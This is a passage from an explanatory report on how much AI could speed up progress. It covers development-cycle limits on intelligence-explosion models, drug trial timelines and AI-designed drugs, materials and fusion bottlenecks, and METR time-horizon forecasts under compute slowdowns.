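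Companies can also keep improving a model after its main training run, for example with more reinforcement learning or better tools. More efficient training also helps, because a model reaches a given level of ability sooner. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. A company could also start a new three-month run every six weeks, but each run would start before the previous one had finished. New models would arrive more often, though researchers would still wait three months to see the full effect of a change.

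The delay matters most if progress accelerates. If every doubling of algorithmic efficiency in the 17-month calculation had to wait for a new three-month run, the nine doublings would take about 29 months, and the pace would never exceed 1.5 times today's. Each run could instead include several doublings. But at ten times today's pace, algorithms would become about 100 times more efficient during a three-month run, so the model would be far out of date by the time it was finished.

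### The time between rounds

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time one round of the feedback loop takes the "generation time". Standard equations treat this feedback as continuous, which lets AI progress become infinitely fast on a fixed date if r is above 1. Ord instead models it as a series of rounds. If every round takes at least a month, no more than 12 can finish in a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so progress can't become infinite by any date, however large the improvements are.

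Progress could become infinite by a fixed date only if the rounds shortened quickly enough. If they took a year, then half a year, then a quarter, and so on, infinitely many would fit into two years, and even a fixed improvement in each round would add up to infinity. But if the rounds took 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, the total time would grow without limit, so progress would remain finite at any date.

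Ord thinks it highly unlikely that companies can shorten the rounds indefinitely. The loops vary in length. An AI agent can redesign the software around it in seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and developing the next generation of chip-making equipment can take decades. Forethought likewise expects software improvements to have the shortest delays and chip production the longest, because producing chips involves building factories. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements early, because each changes only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

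Progress could still become extremely fast before the rounds stopped getting shorter. Suppose each round doubles an AI system's ability. The first round takes six months, and each later round takes 25 per cent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The first seven rounds would take about 21 months and multiply ability 128-fold. From then on, ability would double every month, or increase about 4,000-fold a year, until it approached some other limit. Without the one-month minimum, ability would become infinite after 24 months.

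Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. His measure of feedback, R, compares how much each improvement helps further research with how much harder further progress becomes. If R is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. But when research is very fast, that effect can multiply by at most R in each cycle. With an R of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, it can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however many researchers or chips the company adds. Cutting the cycle to three months would raise the maximum to about fivefold. Burtsev notes that limits on parallel work could slow progress before it reached this maximum.

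Both papers are theoretical, and neither estimates how short a development cycle could become. A minimum cycle length would not necessarily keep progress at a manageable speed either. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, without any further acceleration, companies would make a decade of progress every year. He suggests requiring them to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Release dates are a poor substitute because a company can release models more often by staggering its training runs, without shortening any of them.

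## Laboratory work, clinical trials and construction

Outside AI research, many of the slow steps are physical. Patients have to take a drug for months before doctors know whether it works, and engineers can't find all the faults in a power plant until they have built it. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI predicts that AI will produce much more software, mathematics and desk-based biology by the end of the decade, but that experiments and practical uses will advance proportionally less. It also expects that the drugs regulators approve by 2030 will be ones already in development in 2025, when it made the forecast.

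Progress since then has been uneven in the way Epoch AI expected. A single OpenAI model has produced hundreds of new results in mathematics, while a drug that AI designed for a target AI had also chosen did not enter its final phase of trials until September 2026.

### The stages of a new medicine

A drug project starts with a target, usually a protein that researchers think contributes to a disease. Chemists design a molecule that acts on the target, and animal tests show whether it is safe enough to give to people. In Phase I trials, researchers look for a safe dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase II trials test whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients, and Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. The company then applies for approval from a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

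| Stage | Usual duration | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule design | about 3 years | – |
| Animal tests | about 1 year | – |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 47% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 28% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 55% |
| Approval | 1.3 years | 92% |

The durations from Phase I onwards are averages for 2011–2020 from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. The success rates cover 2014–2023 and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* The work before trials takes about four years in total, according to *Getting pharmaceutical R&D back on target*, and the split between design and animal tests is approximate. The whole process takes about 14.5 years, including 10.5 for trials and approval. Other estimates are shorter, such as the median of 8.3 years for clinical development found in one study of innovative drugs.

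Choosing a target can take far longer than any stage in the table. Epoch AI cites a study of new targets that found a median of 28 years between the start of research and the first clinical trials. Much of the work in that period was basic biology rather than attempts to make a drug. AI could shorten the period a lot if the delay came from overlooked connections in published research, but less if it came from experiments that nobody had done.

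About 6.7 per cent of the drugs that enter Phase I reach the market, so companies need to test about 15 for each approval. The rate was 9.6 per cent in 2006–2015, according to *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*, and 7.9 per cent in 2011–2020, according to the industry association BIO. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) warn in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* that earlier estimates relied on fairly small samples from industry databases, which may be biased.

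Better research tools have not yet made drug development faster or cheaper. The time it takes to bring a drug to market has barely changed in two decades, according to *Some Aspects and Convergence of Human and Veterinary Drug Repositioning*. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending has fallen roughly 80-fold over about six decades.

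### Which change saves the most time

Suppose a drug passes every stage in the table. Instant molecule design would cut its development time from 14.5 years to 11.5. Making the three trial phases half as long would cut it to 9.9 years. Halving the failure rates would save no time, because this drug was going to succeed anyway.

Patients with an untreatable disease, however, have to wait for the first drug that works, and failures can delay it by decades. Suppose companies develop five candidates at a time. They start designing the next five when the previous group has finished Phase II, 9.9 years after its own design began. If each candidate has a 6.7 per cent chance of approval, a group of five has a 29 per cent chance of producing at least one drug. It takes 3.43 groups on average, so the first approval comes after about

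14.5 + 2.43 × 9.9 ≈ 39 years

Halving the failure rate at each stage would raise the Phase II success rate from 28 to 64 per cent and each candidate's overall chance of success from 6.7 to 35 per cent. Five candidates would then have an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one drug.

| Change | Time for a drug that succeeds | Average time to the first success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 years | 39 years |
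| Instant molecule design | 11.5 years | 28 years |
| Trial phases half as long | 9.9 years | 27 years |
| Failure rates halved | 14.5 years | 16 years |
| All three | 6.9 years | 7 years |

Halving failure rates therefore saves the most time where good candidates are scarce. If companies developed 30 candidates at a time instead of five, for example, the first approval would come after about 16 years even at today's failure rates, and halving those rates would save less than a year and a half.

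The calculation assumes that candidates fail independently. But 30 drugs that all act on the wrong target will all fail, even if AI has improved the design of each molecule. *Getting pharmaceutical R&D back on target* argues that better target selection is the key to making drug research more productive.

A tenfold speed-up would be hard to achieve for any one drug. It would cut the 14.5 years in the table to about 17 months, and approval alone takes almost 16 months.

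### AI-designed drugs in human trials

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Some early candidates have failed, including one dropped in Phase I and another that failed in Phase IIa, an early part of Phase II. There is also no agreed definition of an AI-designed drug, because AI can help with one step or all of them.

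Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the most complete test of AI drug discovery so far. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. AI identified its target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. Insilico went from target to a candidate ready for animal safety tests in 18 months, compared with the usual three to four years, according to *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026).

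The Phase IIa trial lasted 12 weeks and measured how much air 71 patients in China could force out after a deep breath. This volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group that took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The result is promising, but the trial divided the patients between placebo and different doses, so each group was small. The investigators called for larger and longer studies.

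The Phase III trial of rentosertib aims to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III under favourable conditions, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). That would be in 2029 or 2030. AI saved about two years before the trials began, but it can't shorten the 52 weeks of treatment. Rentosertib would have about a 51 per cent chance of passing Phase III and winning approval if its chance were average.

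Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is closer to approval in the United States, with an FDA decision due in the first quarter of 2027. Takeda reports Phase III results from nearly 3,000 patients. In the two main trials, about 70 per cent of patients taking zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. According to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*, over 35 per cent of patients taking it in a separate Phase III trial had completely clear skin, more than 2.5 times the rate with Sotyktu, an approved rival.

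The evidence that zasocitinib works is much stronger than the evidence for rentosertib, but zasocitinib is weaker evidence of what AI can do. Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. The drug also acts on the same protein as Sotyktu, so its developers already had good reason to believe the protein was a good target.

In September 2026, China conditionally approved Mprosevir, an AI-assisted drug for mild to moderate COVID-19. It went from discovery of the candidate to the end of trials in only three and a half years, according to Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*. Its developers began with a library of 49 billion compounds. Laboratory screening reduced these to just over 100, and an AI model cut the shortlist to nine within days. Six of the nine performed well in tests.

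AI probably explains only part of that speed. According to Pharmvestnik's *Китай одобрил первый в мире ИИ-препарат от COVID-19*, Mprosevir blocks the same viral enzyme as the drug in Pfizer's Paxlovid. Its developers therefore didn't have to find a new target. COVID-19 also usually lasts only weeks, so a trial can finish much sooner than one for a lung disease that progresses slowly.

The best sign that AI might reduce failures is that small companies built around AI advanced 45 per cent of their drugs beyond Phase II, compared with 29 per cent across the industry, according to PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*. If the Phase II rate in the table rose to 45 per cent and the other rates stayed the same, the overall chance of approval would rise from 6.7 to 10.7 per cent, and companies would need to test about nine drugs per approval instead of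 15.

The comparison rests on limited data. If the 45 per cent were nine successes among 20 drugs, for example, companies with the industry's average success rate would do at least that well about one time in ten. AI companies may also have chosen easier targets.

### Fewer, shorter and overlapping trials

AI may be most useful for choosing which ideas to test. The economics blog Noahpinion argues that AI removes limits on the number of researchers, theoretical work and how much of the literature scientists can read. It describes an OpenAI project in which thousands of agents analysed how disrupting different genes affects cells in the mouse brain. OpenAI's team estimated that a comparable analysis would have taken people months to a year. The agents reproduced earlier findings and suggested new leads, which researchers still have to test in experiments. The project is evidence that AI can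 speed up the search for drug targets, but not yet that those targets lead to better drugs.

Simulation could replace some experiments, and it already has in parts of biology. Epoch AI quotes a malaria researcher whose team had struggled for years to determine a protein's structure until it added a prediction from the AI system AlphaFold. Predicting what a drug will do in the body is harder. A 2025 Epoch AI review found that AI predictions of whether small molecules would bind to proteins were barely better than chance on one realistic test. Models could predict a drug's benefits or toxicity only within narrow areas that experts had defined in advance.

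Researchers are also combining computer models of patients with organ-on-a-chip systems, small devices containing living human cells. Replacing all animal tests with these methods would save only about a year. They could save more time if they identified drugs that would fail in people.

There is better evidence that regulators can save time by accepting earlier measures of success, such as whether tumours shrink rather than whether patients live longer. Drugs that receive accelerated approval, which often relies on such measures, complete clinical development about three years sooner, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. The comparison may overstate the saving, because regulators reserve this route for serious diseases, and companies may choose it for drugs with unusually clear early results.

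An early measure can also mislead. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug intended to prevent premature birth. A larger trial later failed to confirm a benefit, and the agency withdrew approval in 2023. Some AI tools make existing measures easier to use. In December 2025, the FDA qualified one that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials, as Singh reports. Such a tool can make scoring faster and more consistent, but trials still have to wait just as long for the liver to change.

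Companies can also start a trial phase before the previous one finishes. Pfizer and BioNTech began testing their COVID-19 vaccine in people in spring 2020 and received emergency authorisation that December. They had tens of thousands of volunteers, the pandemic was moving fast, and governments were willing to pay for manufacturing before the results arrived. Overlapping phases would be riskier for most drugs, because only 28 per cent pass Phase II. If a company always started Phase III alongside Phase II, it would run more than three Phase III trials for each drug that passed Phase II.

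Overlapping phases may already shorten the development of drugs for rare diseases. One study cited in the same review found a typical development time of 7.2 years, while the typical lengths of the three phases add up to 13.5 years. Heavy overlap could explain the difference, but the two figures might also be based on different sets of drugs.

Faster regulatory review would help less. Drugs that the FDA designates as breakthrough therapies finish development about 1.3 years sooner. The agency's new National Priority Voucher programme aims to complete reviews in one or two months, which would save a little over a year. The programme's first approval came in December 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 updates on FDA’s expedited drug review activity*, but it was for Augmentin XR, an antibiotic first approved more than 20 years earlier. That approval is therefore poor evidence of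 how fast the agency could review a new kind of drug.

Regulators can save more time by not requiring a full approval process for each related product. Epoch AI gives the example of mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can update from year to year without repeating the whole process. If AI developed a method for producing personalised treatments, regulators could similarly approve the method once, rather than each treatment, but they would first need trials to show that it was reliable.

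### From a predicted material to a factory

A new material doesn't usually need clinical trials, but it can take just as long to reach the market. The US government's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011) put the usual time from initial research to first use at 10 to 20 years. The stages include discovery, improving the material's properties, designing a product around it, certification and manufacturing. Scientists proposed lithium-ion batteries in the mid-1970s, for example, but the batteries came into wide use only in the late 1990s.

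AI has greatly sped up the prediction of new materials. Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that their GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, of which about 380,000 should be stable. Other researchers had already made 736 of the structures independently. In 2024, the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

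Robots can make and test some of these predicted materials. In 2023, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory ran for 17 days with little human help. Its robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the products with X-rays, while AI interpreted the measurements and suggested new recipes after failures. The team, led by Gerbrand Ceder, reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets.

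Chemists led by Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop disputed the claim in 2024, concluding that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different atoms were mixed at random, not arranged in the orderly patterns that the computer had predicted. The two arrangements can look very similar in X-ray measurements. Ceder's team defended its results. Both sides agree that the robots could carry out the experiments, but the dispute shows that checking the products can be harder than making them.

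Automated laboratories can test many materials in parallel. At the A-Lab's original pace, one laboratory would need about 300 years to try to make all 380,000 materials that GNoME predicted to be stable, while 300 laboratories would need about a year. They would still have to check which compounds they had made and whether any were useful.

There is little evidence yet that AI gets materials into products sooner. A widely reported 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers claimed that AI helped researchers at a large company discover 44 per cent more materials and develop 17 per cent more product prototypes. MIT, where he had been a student, said in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or findings.

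Even after a material works in the laboratory, a factory has to be able to make it. Researchers may need only a few grams of a battery material, but a factory has to make tonnes with the same purity and performance, at a price customers will pay. Impurities and uneven heating that hardly matter in a small sample can ruin a large batch.

Customers also need to know how long the material will last. Scientists first used perovskites, a family of crystals, in solar cells in 2009, and the cells' laboratory efficiency later rose past 25 per cent. Oxford PV shipped its first commercial panels containing perovskites in 2024. Engineers can measure a panel's efficiency in minutes, but buyers expect panels to work outdoors for about 25 years. Engineers can speed up ageing tests with heat and strong light, but the results are reliable only if the damage is the same as in ordinary use.

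If discovery and laboratory improvement took five of the 15 years needed to bring a product to market, making them instant would make the whole process 1.5 times faster. AI could also shorten the later stages by finding better production methods, but companies would have to test those methods on factory equipment. Robots help most when each test is short and the equipment is cheap enough to duplicate.

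### Designing and building a fusion plant

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium. One approach uses magnets to hold the fuel as a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from the nuclei. Another uses lasers to compress a small fuel pellet. No fusion plant yet supplies electricity to a grid.

AI has helped with the design and control of fusion reactors. In 2022, Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained an AI controller in a simulation, then used it to shape the plasma in an experimental reactor in Lausanne. This is good evidence that simulation can reduce the number of physical trials, although the reactor already existed and had produced data for checking the simulation. Noahpinion mentions a Google scientist's claim that the company's Gemini model has enabled breakthroughs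 in reactor design. Epoch AI considers the eventual effect of AI on fusion highly uncertain.

Building and testing have taken much longer than designers hoped. The US National Ignition Facility, a laser fusion laboratory, took from 1997 to 2009 to build. Its scientists needed another 13 years to get more energy out of a fuel pellet than the lasers delivered to it. Even then, the lasers drew about 100 times as much energy from the grid as the fusion reaction released.

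ITER, an international magnetic fusion reactor in France, shows how construction can delay experiments. In 2006 the partners agreed to build it. In 2024 they postponed the start of deuterium–tritium operation to 2039, partly because builders had to repair misshapen sections of the reactor vessel and cracked cooling pipes. ITER will not generate electricity, so engineers would have to build a power plant afterwards.

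Private companies hope to move faster with smaller reactors. In 2021, Commonwealth Fusion Systems expected that by 2025 its SPARC reactor would produce more energy than it took to heat the plasma. By 2025, the company had moved that date to 2027. This delay is much shorter than ITER's, but the company would still need to build its first power plant after SPARC.

Answering some questions about fusion will require new test facilities as well as a reactor. Fusion produces fast neutrons that damage the reactor's walls, and no existing source can expose materials to enough neutrons at the right energy to reproduce years of damage in a power plant. Europe plans to do this at IFMIF-DONES, a facility in Spain. If a wall had to survive five years and the facility damaged samples twice as fast as the reactor would, each full test would take two and a half years. A power plant must also produce its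 own tritium from lithium, because the natural supply is tiny, and nobody has yet demonstrated this at the scale a plant would need.

Licensing may be a smaller obstacle for fusion than for conventional nuclear power. In 2023, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to regulate fusion machines under a framework that also covers particle accelerators, instead of its rules for fission reactors. Developers still need approval for a site, radiation safety and a grid connection.

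Suppose a company needs two years to design a demonstration reactor, six to build it and three to test it. It then spends two years designing a commercial plant, six building it and one bringing it into operation. The whole process takes 20 years, with licensing done during design and construction. Instant design would save four years. Robots that halved construction time would save six, though robots have not yet done this on a project of this kind. Simulations good enough to make the demonstration reactor unnecessary would save the most time, 11 years.

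Skipping the demonstration reactor would also be the riskiest option, because if the simulation missed a fault that appeared only in a working reactor, the company would have to repair or rebuild a full-size plant. The demonstration reactor provides the measurements that would make a simulation trustworthy, so AI may do more for the second generation of fusion plants than for the first.

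## How one obstacle moves the dates of many technologies

Forecasts for medicines, materials and machines often depend on the same advance in AI, so anything that holds back AI delays many technologies at once, some much more than others. If AI turns out weaker than expected, a technology that is nearly finished will be delayed little, and one that is waiting for a factory to be built may not be delayed at all.

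### A simple arrival-date model

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are not forecasts. A technology needs W years of research at today's pace. Research continues at that pace for a years, and then AI makes it S times faster. A further L years, such as a clinical trial of fixed length, follow the research, and nothing can shorten them. The technology arrives after

a + (W − a)/S + L years

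if W is larger than a. If W is smaller, people finish the research before AI can help, and the technology arrives after W + L years.

Suppose AI makes research ten times faster starting four years from now, and there are no fixed steps (a = 4, S = 10, L = 0). A distant technology that needs 40 more years of work at today's pace arrives in 7.6 years, because people do the first 4 years of work before the speedup and the other 36 take 3.6 years. A nearer technology that needs 10 more years of work arrives in 4.6 years.

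| Change | Distant technology (W = 40) | Nearer technology (W = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 years | 4.6 years |
| AI comes three years late | 10.3 (2.7 later) | 7.3 (2.7 later) |
| Speed-up is 4 instead of 10 | 13.0 (5.4 later) | 5.5 (0.9 later) |
| Both | 15.3 (7.7 later) | 7.8 (3.2 later) |

If AI arrives three years late, both dates slip by 2.7 years. The slip is shorter than the delay because people keep working during the wait, and AI would have taken 0.3 years to do the research they finish in that time. The slip is the same however much work remains, as long as some is left when AI arrives.

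Weaker AI delays distant technologies most because it slows every remaining year of work. With a fourfold speed-up instead of a tenfold one, each year of today's research takes 0.25 years instead of 0.1. That adds 0.15 years for each of 36 years of research on the distant technology, but for only six on the nearer one. In this example, weaker AI and a three-year wait cause equal delays for a technology with 22 years of work left. For anything further off, weaker AI causes the longer delay.

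The very nearest technologies avoid both. If AI came three years late, a technology with five years of work left would slip by 0.9 years, since people would finish it in year five anyway, and one with three years left wouldn't slip.

Steps that AI can't shorten make every date later, but they don't change how far a date slips if AI arrives late or speeds up research less than expected. For a disease whose biology researchers have only begun to study, a drug would take 38.5 years without AI, based on the 28-year median from first research to first trials and the 10.5-year average for trials and approval. If AI made the research before trials ten times faster starting in four years, the drug would take 16.9 years. If that speed-up came three years later, the drug would again be delayed by 2.7 years. If it came on time but was fourfold instead of tenfold, the delay would be 3.6 years. Even an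 infinite speed-up would save only 2.4 years more than a tenfold one, because the four years before it began and the 10.5 years of trials and approval would remain.

The sudden jump in speed is the least realistic part of the model. If AI already doubled the pace of research and the tenfold speed-up still came in year four, the distant technology would arrive in 7.2 years and the nearer one in 4.2. In that case, a three-year delay to the stronger AI would delay the distant technology by 2.4 years but the nearer one by only 0.8, because people using today's AI would finish it in year five. The model also uses the same S for every field, although AI may speed up mathematics far more than biology.

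### Steps that can overlap

The formula adds L to the research time, which is right only if the fixed steps can't start until the research is done. Often the two can happen at the same time. The finishing date then depends on the critical path, the longest sequence of steps that must follow one another.

Suppose the distant technology also needs a factory that takes ten years to build, and a company can start building now. Research finishes after 7.6 years, but the technology has to wait for the factory and arrives in year 10. Research could therefore finish up to 2.4 years later without delaying the technology. If AI comes three years late, research finishes after 10.3 years, and the technology slips by 0.3 years instead of the 2.7 it would slip without the factory. If AI speeds up research only fourfold, research takes 13 years, and the slip is 3 years instead of 5.4.

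Faster research would not bring this technology any sooner, because the factory would still take ten years to build. Building the factory in five years would save only 2.4 years, because research would then take longer than construction.

If the company can't start the factory until research has finished, the times add up to 17.6 years and late AI again causes the full 2.7-year delay. So a forecaster needs to know what can begin early and who would bear the risk. Governments paid for COVID-19 vaccine production before the trial results were in, but few investors would pay for a fusion plant before engineers had settled the design.

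### One delay, or slower growth

As with computing power, a lower growth rate delays AI far more in the long run than a single pause does, and how much more depends on how far away the goal is. Suppose AI systems double in some measure of ability every four months, and one goal is three doublings away and another is nine.

| What happens | Three doublings away | Nine doublings away |
|---|---|---|
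| A doubling every 4 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| The same, after a six-month pause | 18 (6 later) | 42 (6 later) |
| A doubling every 8 months | 24 (12 later) | 72 (36 later) |
| Every 4 months for a year, then every 8 | 12 (no change) | 60 (24 later) |

The pause delays every goal by six months. Slower growth adds four months per doubling, so it delays the further goal three times as long as the nearer one. If the slowdown starts after a year, developers will already have reached the nearer goal, so it delays only the further one.

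*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that long-range forecasts of METR's time horizons are much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the starting level. In its example, OpenAI's o1 has a 50 per cent time horizon of 39 minutes, and a one-month horizon (about 167 hours of work) is eight doublings away. At 218 days per doubling, AI would reach it 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would slip by one doubling, about seven months. If each doubling took twice as long, it would slip by 4.8 years.

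Small errors in the doubling time also add up. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over eight doublings, that change makes the projected date about nine months earlier.

In the arrival-date model, slower growth usually delays technologies in two ways. AI becomes good enough to transform a field later, which raises a, and it is weaker in each year after that than it would have been, which lowers S.

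### Time horizons when compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in computing power would do to METR's trend. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the 50 per cent time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is experimental compute. In the first equation, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The second is the standard equation for research progress, but with experimental compute as the only input.

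The argument then takes three steps:

1. In the long run, the second equation makes A grow λ/β times as fast as E.
2. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, A × C grows in proportion to total research compute.
3. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. That could happen only if a 1 per cent increase in A × C always lengthened the time horizon by the same percentage.

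Time horizons therefore grow in proportion to compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

Compute growth lengthens the time horizon both directly and through research that improves algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that 1 per cent more training compute, with the same algorithms, lengthens the horizon by about 0.45 per cent, so ten times the training compute makes it about 2.8 times as long. Ten times the experimental compute also leads to better algorithms. If λ/β is 0.95, roughly Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, those algorithms eventually lengthen the horizon by another factor of 2.7. Together, the two increases make it about 7.7 times as long. Slower compute growth weakens both effects.

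To test the third step, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms, so differences in their time horizons should come mainly from compute. On logarithmic scales, a single straight-line slope relating time horizon to compute explained 91 per cent of the variation in time horizons within families and benchmarks. This rose to 95 per cent after a correction for the Llama models, which were all trained on the same amount of text. But most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, there were only 30 data points, and the largest models did a little worse than the line predicted. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive.

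The slowdown scenario uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that spending then keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate. It also assumes that the amount of computing power a dollar buys keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its old pace until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

| Time horizon | Success rate | Delay compared with the old trend |
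|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |

The delays are longer for harder milestones because AI reaches the easier ones mostly at the old pace and covers more of the distance to the harder ones at the new, slower pace. A month of work is about two doublings longer than a 40-hour week. Those two doublings would take 14 months on the old trend, but they take about two years longer than that with the slowdown. That implies a doubling time of between one and two years after the slowdown, compared with seven months before it.

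Requiring higher reliability has the same effect as requiring longer tasks, because AI systems can reliably do only much shorter tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent success but only 70 minutes at 80 per cent. The 80 per cent figure matters more to a company that wants to hand over research without checking all of it.

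The delays could be much longer if each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the time horizon less than the one before, as the underperformance of the largest models might indicate. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that allows for this, and it matched the data slightly better than the straight line. With the curve, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. The forecast is therefore more sensitive to a slight curvature in the trend, estimated from 30 points, than to most of the other choices in it.

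The delays could also be much shorter if research doesn't depend so heavily on compute. Experimental compute is the only input to research in the model, so a million automated researchers would contribute nothing, and an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is impossible by assumption. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this. When they added human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI had been growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of time horizons by 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without them.

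That check doesn't cover AI systems doing research, whose numbers could grow much faster than those of human staff. If they kept algorithms improving at the old rate while compute growth halved, only the direct effect of training compute would weaken, and time horizons would grow about 26 per cent more slowly. If they made algorithms improve faster, there might be no slowdown. The forecast thus depends on whether researchers can substitute for chips, and Whitfill and Wu's data were inconclusive on this.

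A reader commenting on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated a shorter delay using different reasoning. The reader credited reinforcement learning with a one-off gain worth about a year of progress, then estimated that with slower growth in compute, the performance the old trend predicted for 2030 would arrive between 2030 and 2032.

### The forecast and the 2026 measurements

Measurements from 2026 can show whether Whitfill and colleagues' starting point still holds and whether AI progress has kept pace with compute. It is too early to test their claims about the effects of the slowdown, which they assume starts around 2028.

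The starting point is already out of date. From o1's 39 minutes, the old trend would have reached about two and a half hours in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, so even its lower end is twice what the trend predicted. (METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised the scores of some recent models.)

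This lead changes which milestones a slowdown would affect. A one-month horizon is less than four doublings from 12 hours. AI would reach it in spring 2028 at the old seven-month pace, or in mid-2027 at the four-month pace seen since 2024. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, starting from earlier models, estimated the end of 2027 at the faster pace. A slowdown that began in 2028 would come too late to delay this milestone much, although Whitfill and colleagues estimated a four-year delay. At 80 per cent success, a one-month horizon is about seven doublings away. AI would reach it in mid-2028 at the faster pace or 2030 at the slower one, so a slowdown could still delay it.

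Evidence from Anthropic bears on whether AI progress tracks growth in compute. METR found that Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, The Indian Express reports. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that share very uncertain.

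If that is right, research sped up for reasons the model leaves out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 per cent. He argues that when AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to give them more experimental compute too, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

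labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With this formula, ten times the labour and the same chips would make progress about 3.5 times faster. Doubling both would double the rate of progress. Compute matters a great deal in this formula, but labour also helps, so slower compute growth would delay time horizons by less than Whitfill and colleagues predict.

Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might overstate the real improvement.

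The same problem affects time horizons, and it is getting worse. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

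A one-month horizon would also mean less than it seems to. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its tasks to work for a new hire or a freelancer with no prior knowledge of the project. METR (2026) also notes that its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves collaboration. It calls speculation about the effects of such long horizons "fraught".

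In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI manages far shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend suggests, and that the gap is widening. If AI's time horizon on real work were always a thirtieth of the benchmark figure, real work would lag by about five doublings, or a constant 20 months at the four-month pace. If the gap is widening, the time horizon on real work takes longer to double, so the lag keeps growing. Naam's comparison of growth rates covers only June to October 2026, which is too short a period to establish a trend, and it includes little from Anthropic, which has released less detailed data.

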